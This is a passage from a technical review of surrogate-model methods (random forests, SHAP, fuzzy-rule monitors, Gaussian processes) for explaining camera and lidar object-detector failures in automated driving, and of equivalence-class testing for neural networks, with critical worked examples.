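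Under these settings, the algorithm would never split the eight objects above because there are too few of them. With ten copies of each, the variances stay the same and the first split goes ahead. Of the 40 near objects, half have the value 0.9 and half 0.8. If an input such as occlusion separates these two halves, the decrease is 0.0025 and the algorithm splits again. Otherwise, it stops.

Kurzidem and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leaf by how many samples they hold and how much the confidences vary:

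| Leaf | Samples | Variation | What it tells the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the size limit | 10 | Low | Nothing definite, since the limit may have prevented a further split |
| Uniform | More than 10 | Low | No further split was worthwhile, so the samples may form an equivalence class |
| Contradictory | More than 10 | High | No available split separates the samples, so the inputs, the data or the model may be at fault |

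Most leaves were at the size limit, so they gave no usable safety information. One uniform leaf contained small objects in heavy noise, which YOLOv5 never reliably detected. A contradictory leaf eventually led the team to identify fog as a factor.

An analyst should check how the software applies the second threshold before drawing conclusions from a contradictory leaf. Kurzidem and colleagues used the scikit-learn library, which multiplies Δ by the node's share of all training samples before comparing it with the minimum decrease. In a training set of 10,000, a node with 50 samples, half at 0.9 and half at 0.1, could have a perfect split with a Δ of 0.16. Multiplying by 50 ÷ 10,000 gives 0.0008, which is below a threshold of 0.001, so the algorithm stops. The leaf would look contradictory even though an input could separate the two groups. Kurzidem and colleagues report that they inspected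 all the settings that might explain their results, but they do not say whether their threshold of 0.001 applies to Δ before or after the multiplication.

### Real streets and Shapley values

In *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020) tested three detectors, SSD, Faster-RCNN and RetinaNet, on nuScenes, a public dataset recorded on real streets in Boston and Singapore. They adapted the detectors to one part of the dataset, then ran them on another part with 126,000 annotated objects and noted which objects each detector found.

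They began with 22 items of metadata per object, some from the annotations and some calculated, such as the object's distance and its angle to the camera. They then removed seven that largely repeated others. A "night" label, for example, adds little once the time of day is known. For each detector, they trained a random forest on about 90,000 objects to predict whether an object would be detected or missed, and tested it on the other 36,000.

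Using metadata alone, the forests correctly predicted whether the detector would find an object for 84.8% of objects with SSD, 82.6% with RetinaNet and 81.4% with Faster-RCNN. RetinaNet found 69% of the test objects, so a surrogate that always predicted "detected" would be right 69% of the time. The RetinaNet forest was well above this baseline, but it correctly predicted only 72.6% of the misses, compared with 87.1% of the detections, and it was wrong 28% of the time when it predicted a miss.

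In a preliminary comparison on RetinaNet, a single decision tree reached only 77.3%. The team preferred the forest and explained its predictions with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. SHAP starts from the forest's average output and divides the difference between that average and a particular prediction among the inputs. The contribution of input f is

φ_f = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! ÷ N!] × [M(S ∪ {f}) − M(S)]

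where N is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs without f, and M(S) is the forest's prediction when it knows only the inputs in S. In words, φ_f is the average change in the prediction when f becomes known, over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Ponn and colleagues illustrate this with a car 30 metres away. The forest's average output is 0.63, and its prediction for this car is 0.70. Suppose it would predict 0.78 given only that the object is a car, and 0.60 given only the distance. Adding "car" first raises the prediction by 0.15, and adding it after the distance raises it by 0.10, so its contribution is the average, 0.125. By the same method, the distance contributes −0.055. The two contributions add up to 0.07, the difference between 0.63 and 0.70.

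For a real pedestrian in one of the images, the forest predicted 0.600, against an average of 0.629. The prediction rose because the person was close and not cut off by the image border, and fell because the box was small and the category was "pedestrian". RetinaNet did detect this person. Over 1,000 random objects, occlusion and the exact object class had the largest average effect and rain the smallest. In simple counts, adults were roughly 10% more likely to be detected than children, and objects seen from the side were about 20 percentage points less likely to be detected than those seen from the front or back.

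Ponn and colleagues warn that a small effect in this analysis may only reflect the dataset. Glare, for example, had little effect, but nuScenes contains no images with very strong glare. An engineer who relied on the ranking alone might leave low sun out of the test plan.

A later study at TU Darmstadt, *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024), applied the same approach to pedestrians and added lidar. It compared three camera detectors with three lidar detectors. The camera detectors' performance depended mostly on distance, apparent size and occlusion. The lidar detectors were more sensitive to whether the pedestrian was moving, and did worse with people who were standing, sitting or lying down.

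Kuznietsov and colleagues were also more cautious about the forest, noting that it does not necessarily represent the true nature of the problem. They therefore compared its rankings with those from rank correlation and mutual information, two statistics that need no surrogate and relate one factor at a time to the errors. All three methods broadly agreed for the cameras, but the forest's ranking differed considerably for the lidars. The forest may have captured combinations of factors that the simpler statistics cannot detect, or it may have misrepresented the detectors, and the comparison alone cannot show which.

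### Rules checked on new scenes

A simulator allows a stronger check because engineers can generate new scenes that satisfy a rule and see whether the detector fails. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* with Scenic, a programming language for describing families of scenes. One of their programs places a car at a random spot on a traffic island, 5 to 20 metres away, at any time between 6:00 and 18:00. The video game *Grand Theft Auto V* then renders the images.

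The team had trained the detector, SqueezeDet, on 10,000 other images from the game. They generated 950 images for each of four scenarios to learn rules from, and another 950 to test the rules. An image counted as correct if its F1 score was above 0.8. F1, which combines precision and recall, is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

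Kim and colleagues extracted rules with decision trees and with anchors, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to fix a prediction in the neighbourhood of one example. Anchors need a very large number of predictions, and rendering a scene for each would have been too slow. The team therefore trained a random forest as a stand-in for the game and the detector together. The anchor rules are thus strictly rules about the forest. To test them on SqueezeDet itself, the team wrote each failure rule back into the Scenic program and generated 500 new images:

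| Scenario | Failures in the original program | Failures with the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car intruding over a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Cars merging in front of a rising sun | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Car cutting in, oncoming car over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% |

Rules for success also worked, and the best one for the traffic island raised the share of correct images from 65.3% to 89.4%. It required only that the car's x coordinate on the game's map be at least −198.1, which here meant the car was more than about 11 metres away. The failure rule required a certain car model less than 8.84 metres away. Surprisingly, then, SqueezeDet did worse with nearby cars. Ponn and colleagues saw a similar drop for very large boxes and suggest that familiar features are lost when an object fills the image, which might also explain this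 result.

The new images make these rules more credible than a ranking from SHAP, but the rules' recall on the test images was very low and in some cases zero, so most failures occurred outside the conditions they describe. Some rules are also hard to interpret. The rule for the fourth scenario specifies the models of three cars and the amounts of red, green and blue in their paint, and it is difficult to see how an engineer could use this information.

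The junction scenario gave the weakest result. Kim and colleagues suspect this was because the game added pedestrians that were not specified in the Scenic program. SqueezeDet often mistook these pedestrians for cars, and the game provided no data on them, so no rule could include them.

### Fuzzy rules as a monitor

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, wanted a surrogate that engineers could read during development and that could also run in the car and warn of unreliable conditions. They used fuzzy rules, in which an image belongs to a condition to a certain degree. Each condition has a prototype p, a typical combination of properties, and the membership of an image with properties o is

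μ(o) = 1 ÷ (1 + ‖o − p‖² ÷ σ²)

where σ measures how widely the condition spreads. Membership is 1 at the prototype and 0.5 at a distance of σ.

The detector was YOLOv5x6, a large version of YOLOv5, and the images came from the BDD100K driving dataset, with 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. The properties were weather, type of road and time of day, together with brightness, contrast, clearness and blur measured from the image. Kurzidem and colleagues would exclude blur as a technical property with no clear meaning in the world, although their own "noise variance" is not much clearer. The algorithm found ten conditions and marked two as unreliable: a very dark city street on a clear night, and a city street on an overcast day. Salvi and colleagues listed both as exclusions in a description of the operational design domain.

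They then tested the rules as a monitor within the remaining domain and compared them with random guessing and with other monitors trained on the same data. The figures below are for hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooks a stopped car ahead. Safety gain is the share of all images in which the monitor catches a hazardous miss, and availability cost is the share in which it raises an alarm when there is no hazardous miss.

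| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 43% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely disturbs the driver, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little room for improvement because the worst conditions were already excluded. Their argument has some merit, since the hazardous misses made up only about 0.5% of roughly 2,300 images, or about eleven. But with so few cases, the test can hardly show that the monitor improves safety. The monitor caught only about 4% of all misses, hazardous or not.

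The decision tree was hardly better than guessing here, whereas Ponn and colleagues' forest predicted almost three quarters of RetinaNet's misses. A forest is somewhat more accurate than a tree, but the inputs probably explain more of the difference. Ponn and colleagues described each object, including its size and how much of it was hidden, while Salvi and colleagues described only the whole image. Two cars in the same image can differ greatly in how easy they are to detect.

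### One surrogate per detector

In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a Gaussian process as a surrogate to choose which of 729 combinations of fog, rain and darkness to test, with nine levels of each. The Gaussian process predicts a score for each untested combination from nearby tested ones and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. After each test, the program picks the combination that should most reduce uncertainty about where the detector passes and fails. The detector passed if its F1 score was at least 0.65 on street images from the KITTI dataset with artificial weather added.

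On average, 69 tests were enough to locate the boundary accurately, but that boundary applied to only one detector. Using one detector's surrogate to judge another raised the share of wrong pass-or-fail decisions from 0.95% to 34.5%, and 12.3% were still wrong after correcting for the detectors' different overall levels. YOLO11s, the detector with the best score in clear weather, was the only one of three to fail in moderate fog with the lowest light.

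This seems to conflict with Ponn and colleagues, who found the same trends for all their detectors, but both findings can be true. Every detector may get worse as objects become more hidden or fog thickens, while the point at which its performance becomes unacceptable differs. The safety case depends on that point, so engineers should rebuild the surrogate whenever they replace the detector, and probably after retraining it as well.

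### What a surrogate can and cannot explain

A surrogate describes how a detector's results vary with the chosen properties, but not how the network computes those results. Suppose one network recognises cars by their wheels and another by the shadow underneath. If both fail beyond 60 metres, surrogates based on distance and occlusion could be identical, yet only the second network might fail on an overcast day, when there are no shadows. Other methods use information from inside the network. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), for example, predicts a detector's errors from the activity of its internal layers. This can show which layers best indicate a coming error, but not which scenes an engineer should film to collect more data.

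A surrogate that fits poorly can also lead to explanations of detections that never happened. Ponn and colleagues consider an accuracy of up to 84.8% sufficient to transfer the forest's explanations to the detector, but RetinaNet missed 3,046 test objects that the forest predicted it would find. SHAP would explain each of these misses as a detection. They are also the misses that the known factors account for least, so they deserve the closest look. An analyst should at least check that the surrogate's prediction for an object was correct before using the explanation.

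High fidelity helps, but it does not guarantee that a surrogate captures a network's strengths. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained simple surrogates for networks that predict numerical values. Some matched their network closely but did not reproduce its advantage over a simpler model. In several cases, they predicted the real data less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. Eshbaugh did not study detectors, but the same could happen with them if most objects are easy and a surrogate's high fidelity comes mainly from those.

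A correct rule may not describe an insufficiency. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) studied such rules for control and network systems in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*. One rule was that an aircraft's autopilot fails to climb when the nose points down and the throttle is almost closed. This is true but reveals no fault in the autopilot. The equivalent for a camera would be a rule that the detector misses pedestrians who are completely hidden. Jodat and colleagues leave experts to identify such cases.

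Rare conditions are the hardest to see in a surrogate tree. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, examined decision systems that reject every member of a certain group. They had expected a surrogate tree to show this in one of its first splits, but found that the system's operator could push the split arbitrarily far down the tree. With a detector, rarity has a similar effect without any manipulation. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, and the detector gives them a confidence of 0.1 and everyone else 0.9. By the formula above, splitting off wheelchair users at the top of the tree lowers the impurity by 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.8² = 0.00064. That is below the threshold of 0.001, so the tree would not make the split there, even though the detector misses all of them. The split may still appear further down if earlier splits happen to concentrate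 wheelchair users in a smaller group, but only if the table includes wheelchair use.

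## From groups of similar results to equivalence classes

Testers of conventional software routinely use a single test to stand in for a group of similar inputs. They can trust this method because of how conventional programs work. Neural networks work differently, so one test may not be able to stand in for all the objects in a surrogate tree's leaf, even if the detector responded to them all in the same way.

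### One test for many inputs

ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the foundation syllabus of an international board that certifies software testers, calls the method equivalence partitioning. Testers divide possible inputs into non-overlapping equivalence classes. If one value exposes a defect, any other value from the same class should expose it too, so one test per class is sufficient.

*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) illustrates equivalence classes with a car's braking system. The testers divide speed into four ranges, one of them 30 to 80 km/h, and assume that tests at 35 and 72 km/h will have the same result. This assumption, known as the uniformity hypothesis, is reasonable if the program contains a line such as "if speed is at most 80", because the program then runs the same code for every speed in the range.

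Programmers are more likely to make mistakes at the edges of a range, so testers also use boundary value analysis, which tests the edge values and their neighbours. ISTQB gives the example of a programmer who writes "x = 10" instead of "x ≤ 10". Tests at 10 and 11 would pass, and only a test at 9 would be likely to reveal the mistake.

*Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (2026) recovers equivalence classes from undocumented, compiled automotive firmware. The method only works for functions that consist of pure logic, with explicit inputs and observable outputs.

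### Why similar images can give different results

A tiny change to an image can alter a neural network's result. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) tested several detectors on two datasets and found a severe lack of robustness to shifts as small as one pixel. One cause is down-sampling. Many networks shrink the image internally by keeping, for example, only the largest number from each small block, and a shift changes which numbers fall into the same block.

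*The Elephant in the Room* (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. Depending on the elephant's position, the detector found it, missed it or labelled it as something else, such as a chair. Objects that did not touch the elephant also changed label or disappeared. The scene is contrived, but the effect on other objects is a problem for equivalence classes, because engineers describe a pedestrian by distance, size and occlusion and leave out the rest of the image, which can also affect the result.

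Recent video systems still have this problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) measures, for each traffic sign, the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the label stays the same. If a sign appears in ten frames and the system mislabels only the fifth, the label changes in two of the nine pairs, so the consistency is 78%. *Albireo* (2026), a video object detection framework, keeps a recently confident detection for up to two frames after the detector loses it, because blur, lighting or a change in apparent size can lower a visible object's confidence score below the threshold. Keeping it for five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the screen.

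Two consecutive frames of the same sign would fall into the same class under almost any description an engineer might write. If even these frames can get different results, engineers cannot justify a class by the similarity of its members alone.

### From a leaf to a candidate class

Kurzidem and colleagues therefore use the results to propose equivalence classes. In their surrogate for YOLOv5, each uniform leaf (one with more than 10 samples with similar confidences) is a candidate class.

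The splits on the path to the leaf become the boundaries of the class. Suppose these splits are "noise above 50%", "area at most 4 m²" and "noise above 70%". The 70% limit makes the 50% limit redundant, so the class contains every object of at most 4 m² at more than 70% noise. Distance and occlusion do not appear on the path, so the class places no limit on them.

A leaf may look uniform only because the tree's random subset of the data left out the samples that would contradict it. The team therefore applied each leaf's boundaries to the complete dataset and accepted a class only if all the samples inside them had similar outputs. Some candidates that were uniform in particular trees failed this check.

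Among the candidates, Kurzidem and colleagues chose the one with the least restrictive boundaries:

| Input | Range in the class |
|---|---|
| Object area | At most 3.6233 m² |
| Noise variance | At least 74% |
| Object distance | Any |
| Object occlusion | Any |

No object in this class had a confidence above 0.1, so YOLOv5 effectively detected none of them. The class came from several trees, whose leaves held 15 samples on average.

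If area means the area of the object's side facing the camera, the class is worryingly broad. That area is less than one square metre for an adult, so at this noise level the class would include almost every pedestrian, even one close to the car and in full view.

The team then tested the limit on new scenes in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, YOLOv5 detected several objects under ideal conditions but only one, with an area of 3.753 m², when the team raised the noise to 74%. The other tests broadly confirmed the limit, though YOLOv5 sometimes lost objects before they reached it. The team could not verify the exact figure of 3.6233 m² because CARLA offers only ready-made objects, and calculating their areas introduced some rounding and conversion error.

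### Whether one test is enough

Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that "one singular test is sufficient" to verify the detector's response to everything in this class. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that YOLOv5 very probably fails on most objects of this kind.

With only 15 samples, a detector that found one in ten such objects would still miss all of them about one time in five. The samples are also not a random draw, because the algorithm chose splits that would make the leaf uniform. The check against the complete dataset is useful, but that dataset includes the samples the trees learned from, and the paper's text does not give the number that fell inside the boundaries. The CARLA scenes are the only new evidence, and they showed that the boundary is approximate.

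The method does not justify the four decimal places in 3.6233. The scikit-learn library places a split midway between two neighbouring samples, so the digits depend on which objects were in the data. A tester of ordinary software would try values on both sides of the limit. ISTQB's *Boundary Value Analysis white paper* (2025) gives an example in which a program should treat the whole numbers 1 to 4 differently from 5 and 6, so the tester tries 1, 4, 5 and 6. The class here has two continuous inputs, so its edge consists of lines along which area or noise varies, and two or three tests cannot cover them.

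The shape of the class may also be wrong. A tree can produce only straight boundaries parallel to the axes, whereas the detector's real limit is probably a curve, with larger objects being missed as the noise increases. That would explain why YOLOv5 lost some objects early, although conversion errors could too. Kurzidem and colleagues did not investigate whether a finer division would fit better.

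For safety, mistakes outside this class matter more than mistakes inside it. If YOLOv5 occasionally detects an object classed as undetectable, the vehicle team has been too cautious. But if the team treats objects just outside the class as detectable, it may rely on the camera where the camera fails. For a class of objects that YOLOv5 is thought to always detect, mistakes inside the class would matter more, because a missed object could be a pedestrian.

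One test could stand for the class if moving each input in a given direction never improved performance. The tester would then pick the easiest member of the class, with the largest permitted area, the least noise, no occlusion and the most favourable distance. If the detector missed that object, it would miss all the others. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reasoning for braking in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. If a car that starts faster never ends up slower after braking over the same distance, a safe stop from the highest speed implies safe stops from all lower speeds.

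However, they also found that five of the eight open autopilots they tested broke such rules. All four end-to-end AI systems failed an easier case after passing a harder one, in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases in the affected scenarios. Among the other four autopilots, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of lane-change tests. LMDrive, one of the AI systems, merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when the team added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, which should have made no difference. These results concern driving decisions, but the same assumption is risky for a detector too, because SqueezeDet did worse with nearby cars than with more distant ones.

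Wiesbrock and Großmann adapt equivalence classes to machine learning by requiring every test in a class to have the same probability of failure, rather than the same result. Testers then estimate that probability. Suppose a developer puts the failure rate within one class at 5%, give or take half a percentage point. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that, with a one-in-five risk of error in either direction, checking this takes at least 9,326 tests, of which no more than 513 may fail. Confirming that a detector almost always fails takes far fewer tests, but a single miss is not enough, although a single detection can refute the class.

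Almost all the classes that Kurzidem and colleagues found describe technical limits, such as a maximum detection distance or the combination of small area and heavy noise. The team was still investigating what the few others mean. The technical limits help engineers decide where the vehicle may operate, but like a low test score, they do not show at which level the insufficiency lies. A class also depends on how the engineers define its inputs. The team later separated fog from the other disturbances in "noise variance", and acknowledged that it would have to re-evaluate the affected class.

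### Classes that experts believe in

*Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) starts with classes proposed by experts and keeps each one until a test contradicts it. For example, an expert may believe that a detector will find any vehicle ahead on a straight road in sunny weather.

The experts first choose categories, such as time of day and whether there is a vehicle ahead. Each category has a set of values, and every input has exactly one value in each category. A function called evl then evaluates the network's output, for instance by checking it against the ground truth. A network f demonstrates believed equivalence over a set of tests if, for any two tests x₁ and x₂ in the set,

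same value in every category ⇒ evl(x₁, f(x₁)) = evl(x₂, f(x₂))

Cheng and Yan call the equivalence "believed" because the definition covers only tests that engineers have already run, not the other inputs in the class.

Two values for time (day or night) and two for the vehicle (present or absent) give four classes. Suppose the detector has found every vehicle by day, and then misses a white lorry in heavy snow. If the detector is at fault, the developers can change it until its results agree again. Otherwise the experts refine the classes. In Cheng and Yan's example, they add a category for snow and split "vehicle present" into white vehicles and others. This makes 12 classes (two values for time, two for snow and three for the vehicle), and most of the new ones have no tests yet.

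Refinement removes the contradiction from the records, but it does not correct the missed detection of the lorry or establish its cause. If all earlier tests took place without snow, a snow category separates the lorry from them whether or not snow caused the miss. Cheng and Yan prove that a suitable new category always resolves the contradiction, because it separates the new test from all the earlier ones. To find out whether snow or colour was responsible, an engineer has to test white vehicles without snow and dark vehicles in snow.

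### Finding where to cut

With numerical inputs, a program can suggest where to split a class. As an invented example, take a network that controls a car's acceleration, and a class with speeds of 20 to 30 m/s and gaps of 20 to 60 metres to the car ahead. Three tests led to slow acceleration:

- 24 m/s with a gap of 50 metres
- 26 m/s with a gap of 54 metres
- 28 m/s with a gap of 48 metres

A new test at 25 m/s with a gap of 30 metres leads to braking. No single speed threshold can separate it from the other tests, because they lie on both sides of it, at 24 and 26 m/s. A gap threshold anywhere between 30 and 48 metres works, and 39 metres leaves the most room on both sides.

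Cheng and Yan's analytical method also calculates how far all the inputs can move in any direction from the new test without changing the result. The program can then draw a class with a guaranteed margin around the new test, rather than one that contains little more than a single point. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, engineers can write the calculation as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. The calculation is too slow for large modern networks.

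The lazy method checks only a few directions. It starts at the new test and moves towards the nearest earlier tests in fixed steps, running the network at each step. If the result changes at gaps of 36, 38 and 40 metres on three such paths, the program takes the shortest distance and cuts at 36 metres. Some inputs with a gap of 37 metres then belong to the class for acceleration even though they lead to braking. If a later test uses one of these inputs, the program has to cut again.

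Cheng and Yan tried the lazy approach on two driving modules based on public examples from MathWorks. One keeps the car in its lane by choosing a steering angle from six inputs, including lateral velocity and the previous steering angle. The other is an adaptive cruise control with five inputs, two of which the team held constant. In both, the evaluation function sorted the output into five ranges, such as "strong left" or "slow braking", so a class groups inputs that lead to similar commands, whether or not those commands are correct. Every input began as a single interval. Multiplying the numbers of intervals gives the number of possible classes:

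| Module | Test cases | Intervals per input | Possible classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 |
| Lane keeping | 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11,689,920 |
| Cruise control | 1,000 | 221, 27, 1 | 5,967 |
| Cruise control | 10,000 | 307, 70, 5 | 107,450 |

In the lane-keeping module, the number of intervals grew slowly after about 40,000 test cases. Cheng and Yan explain that most new cases agreed with existing ones by then. They may be right, but a new case also counts as consistent if its class contains no earlier test, and at least 99% of the possible classes were still empty after 80,000 cases. Many of the empty classes may never occur in driving, so coverage of the relevant ones could be better than this figure suggests. Checking the explanation would require knowing how many new cases fell into classes that already contained tests.

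The number of intervals for each input also depends on the fixed order in which the program tries the inputs, so it does not show which inputs matter most. Lateral velocity came first and had 28 intervals after 1,000 cases, while the previous steering angle had 2. When the team reversed the order, lateral velocity had 1 and the previous steering angle had 16. An engineer looking for the cause of a failure could easily mistake this effect for a property of the network.

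Neither module processes images. The lorry in the snow is only an illustration, and the lazy method would be difficult to apply to it because the method needs inputs that engineers can change in small steps. They could vary snow this way in a simulator, but not in a recorded photograph.

### Classes computed from the network

All these classes use human descriptions such as area or snow. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) instead calculates classes directly from a trained network, for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. The paper notes that until recently people assumed this was impossible for image networks, even approximately. It treats the network as a mathematical function of the pixels and approximates the sets of images that the network classifies the same way.

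Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) base statistical tests on such classes in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. The tests estimate the probability that the network still makes systematic errors, such as classifying a further group of images that show obstacles as "no obstacle", and put an upper confidence limit on that probability. They argue that testers can justify a claim of comprehensive coverage because the classes come from the network's internal structure.

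This avoids relying on an engineer's description, which may omit something the network responds to. But the classes are sets of pixel patterns, and an engineer would still have to work out what the images in a class have in common on the road. Wiesbrock and Großmann also doubt that the approach will scale, noting that it was demonstrated on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. For complex scenes, they suspect that there may not be enough labelled data and that the classes may not form a manageable partition.

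## Finding a missing input by ruling out the model and the data

Kurzidem and colleagues took their equivalence classes from leaves in which YOLOv5 responded to every object in much the same way. Other leaves were contradictory, and the team used one to search for a factor missing from its table of test results.

The algorithm should have split any leaf with more than 10 samples and widely varying confidences. If it did not, either the surrogate is the wrong kind of model, the samples are too few or badly distributed, or the table has no column that separates the good results from the bad ones. An analyst who can rule out the first two explanations can conclude that an input is missing.

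"Model", "data" and "input" refer here to the surrogate, not to YOLOv5. The model is the random forest, the data are the rows of the table, and the missing input is a missing column. Engineers can therefore use the argument to learn that their description of the scene is incomplete, but not why the detector fails in the condition they eventually add.

### The leaf and the alternative models

Similar contradictory leaves turned up in several trees, so an accident of one tree's random selection of rows is an unlikely cause. The team picked a leaf with comparatively broad limits:

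| Input | Range in the leaf |
|---|---|
| Object distance | 18.85 to 31.25 m |
| Object area | At least 2.018 m² |
| Object occlusion | Any |
| Noise variance | 62% to 78% |

The team examined the model first by training two more surrogates that people can still read. One used boosting, which builds trees one after another and gives more weight to samples that earlier trees predicted badly. This should help especially with contradictory leaves. The other used multi-output regression, which predicts several targets together. The team hoped that errors in the box would help predict the confidence.

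All three surrogates predicted very high and very low confidences relatively well, but all had outliers. Kurzidem and colleagues concluded that none was significantly better than the others, so changing the model would not resolve the leaf.

Their error figures fit this conclusion poorly. The original forest had a mean squared error of 0.0225, and the largest reported improvement cut this by 0.0122, or 54%. The mean absolute error, originally 0.08, fell by up to 0.0232, or 29%. The team dismisses these large gains without reporting a statistical test.

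The team tested the multi-output model on a different test set, which left out all misses because a missed object has no box. The paper does not say which model achieved the largest improvement. If it was the multi-output model, the different test set may explain part of the gain, although leaving out misses removes easy cases as well as hard ones. If it was the boosted model, changing the model removed more than half of the squared error, so the original forest caused at least part of that error.

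The new models should be judged on whether they do better on objects within this leaf's limits, not on their average over the whole test set. The team explains that comparing leaves across models would take extensive effort because the trees are built differently. An analyst can avoid comparing the trees by taking the test objects within the limits and calculating each model's error on them.

### Two inputs that matter only together

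All three surrogates can probably also miss a pair of inputs that is informative only in combination, because tree algorithms are usually greedy. A greedy algorithm chooses the split with the largest immediate benefit at each node. This trial could not reveal that weakness.

As an invented example, take a detector that works well when an object fills a moderate part of the image, and badly when the object is tiny or fills the whole frame. A leaf holds 4,000 objects, 1,000 in each of four groups, with these confidences:

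| | Small object | Large object | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Far | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Distance and area together predict every confidence exactly. But splitting by either one alone gives two groups that each have a mean confidence of 0.5, so neither split reduces the variance. The algorithm therefore stops and leaves a contradictory leaf with a variance of 0.16. If it had split by distance anyway, splitting both halves by area would have removed all of that variance.

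Elimination gives the wrong answer here. Other greedy models would get stuck in the same place, and the data are perfectly balanced, so the analyst would conclude that an input is missing even though both relevant inputs are already in the table. An approximate balance can have the same effect. If the large, far objects had a confidence of 0.8, the best first split would reduce the variance by only about 0.0006, which is below the threshold of 0.001. The groups do have to be large, because with 20 objects in each, the random selection of rows would often upset the balance enough to permit a first split.

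In this pattern, known as XOR or "exclusive or", each of the two inputs becomes useful only after a split on the other. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) prove in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* that the number of samples greedy trees, and forests made of them, need to learn this pattern grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

That proof is about tables with many irrelevant inputs. For a table with four inputs, the bound is less than one sample, so it doesn't constrain anything. In the example above, the tree fails because of its threshold. Without one, it would soon split on distance or area by chance and then find the other. Tan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they gave one of the two inputs a very weak effect of its own. This was enough for the trees to learn the pattern, but the team had tuned the threshold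 to the data. The weak effect reduced the variance by only 0.0004, so a fixed threshold of 0.001 would have prevented that first split.

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University recommend growing a large tree and then pruning it, because a split that looks bad may lead to a good one below it. Tan and colleagues mention the GUIDE algorithm, which tests pairs of inputs, and methods that search for the best whole tree. With four inputs, an analyst can plot all six pairs. Kurzidem and colleagues show one of these plots, distance against noise, and report that adding occlusion did not seem to resolve the contradictions.

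### When the software stops early

The stopping rule could also produce a contradictory leaf, because scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestRegressor* weights each decrease in impurity by the node's share of the training samples. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed 0.25. With a threshold of 0.001, a node with less than 0.4% of the training samples never splits, however contradictory it is.

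Most of the team's leaves had exactly 10 samples, which counts against this explanation. Under the weighted rule, splitting off 10 samples from a training set of N can produce a decrease of at most 10 ÷ N, so such leaves could not exist if N were above 10,000. Either the training set was smaller than that or the team applied its threshold differently. The 2023 paper gives neither N nor the number of samples in the contradictory leaf, and those two numbers would largely settle whether the explanation is correct.

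scikit-learn has other settings with similar effects. One demands a minimum number of samples on each side of a split, and another restricts each split to a random choice of inputs. The team reports that it checked all such settings.

### Ruling out the data

Next, the team checked the distribution of the samples and found that area and occlusion were somewhat unbalanced. Area was unbalanced because objects in the simulator have fixed sizes. Occlusion was unbalanced because it takes at least two objects, one of which is not hidden, and with three or more, several can be fully hidden. Kurzidem and colleagues judged these imbalances too small to explain the leaf.

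They did not collect more data. The leaf already had more samples than the minimum for a split, so they expected extra samples to change little. Either the leaf would remain mixed, or the new samples would form a separate group that the existing inputs could split off. They argued that the original contradiction would remain in both cases.

Their own plot of the leaf gives a reason to doubt this. Many objects at about 21 metres had similar conditions but different confidences, some high and some low. At 23 metres, low confidences formed an almost straight line. Distance is one of the four inputs, so a tree can isolate such a line with a cut on either side.

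Suppose the leaf had 100 objects, with 10 on the line at a confidence of 0.1 and 45 on each side averaging 0.6. A cut just before 23 metres would reduce the variance by 0.0020, twice the threshold, and a second cut just beyond it would isolate the line. The trees made no such cuts, probably because there were too few objects on the line or because the weighted threshold stopped the tree first. The team infers that the limit at 23 metres "must not be represented well in the available data". This is a data-level problem, which more samples at this distance might well have solved.

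The list of three explanations also leaves out chance. Two frames can have the same amount of random pixel noise in different patterns, and detectors can react to very small changes in an image. No engineer could put the exact noise pattern in a specification, even if it counts as a missing input. In a simulator, the team could have tested for this by rendering the same scene several times with fresh noise. If the confidence had jumped between 0.1 and 0.9, a new column describing the scene would not have explained the difference.

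### From the line at 23 metres to fog

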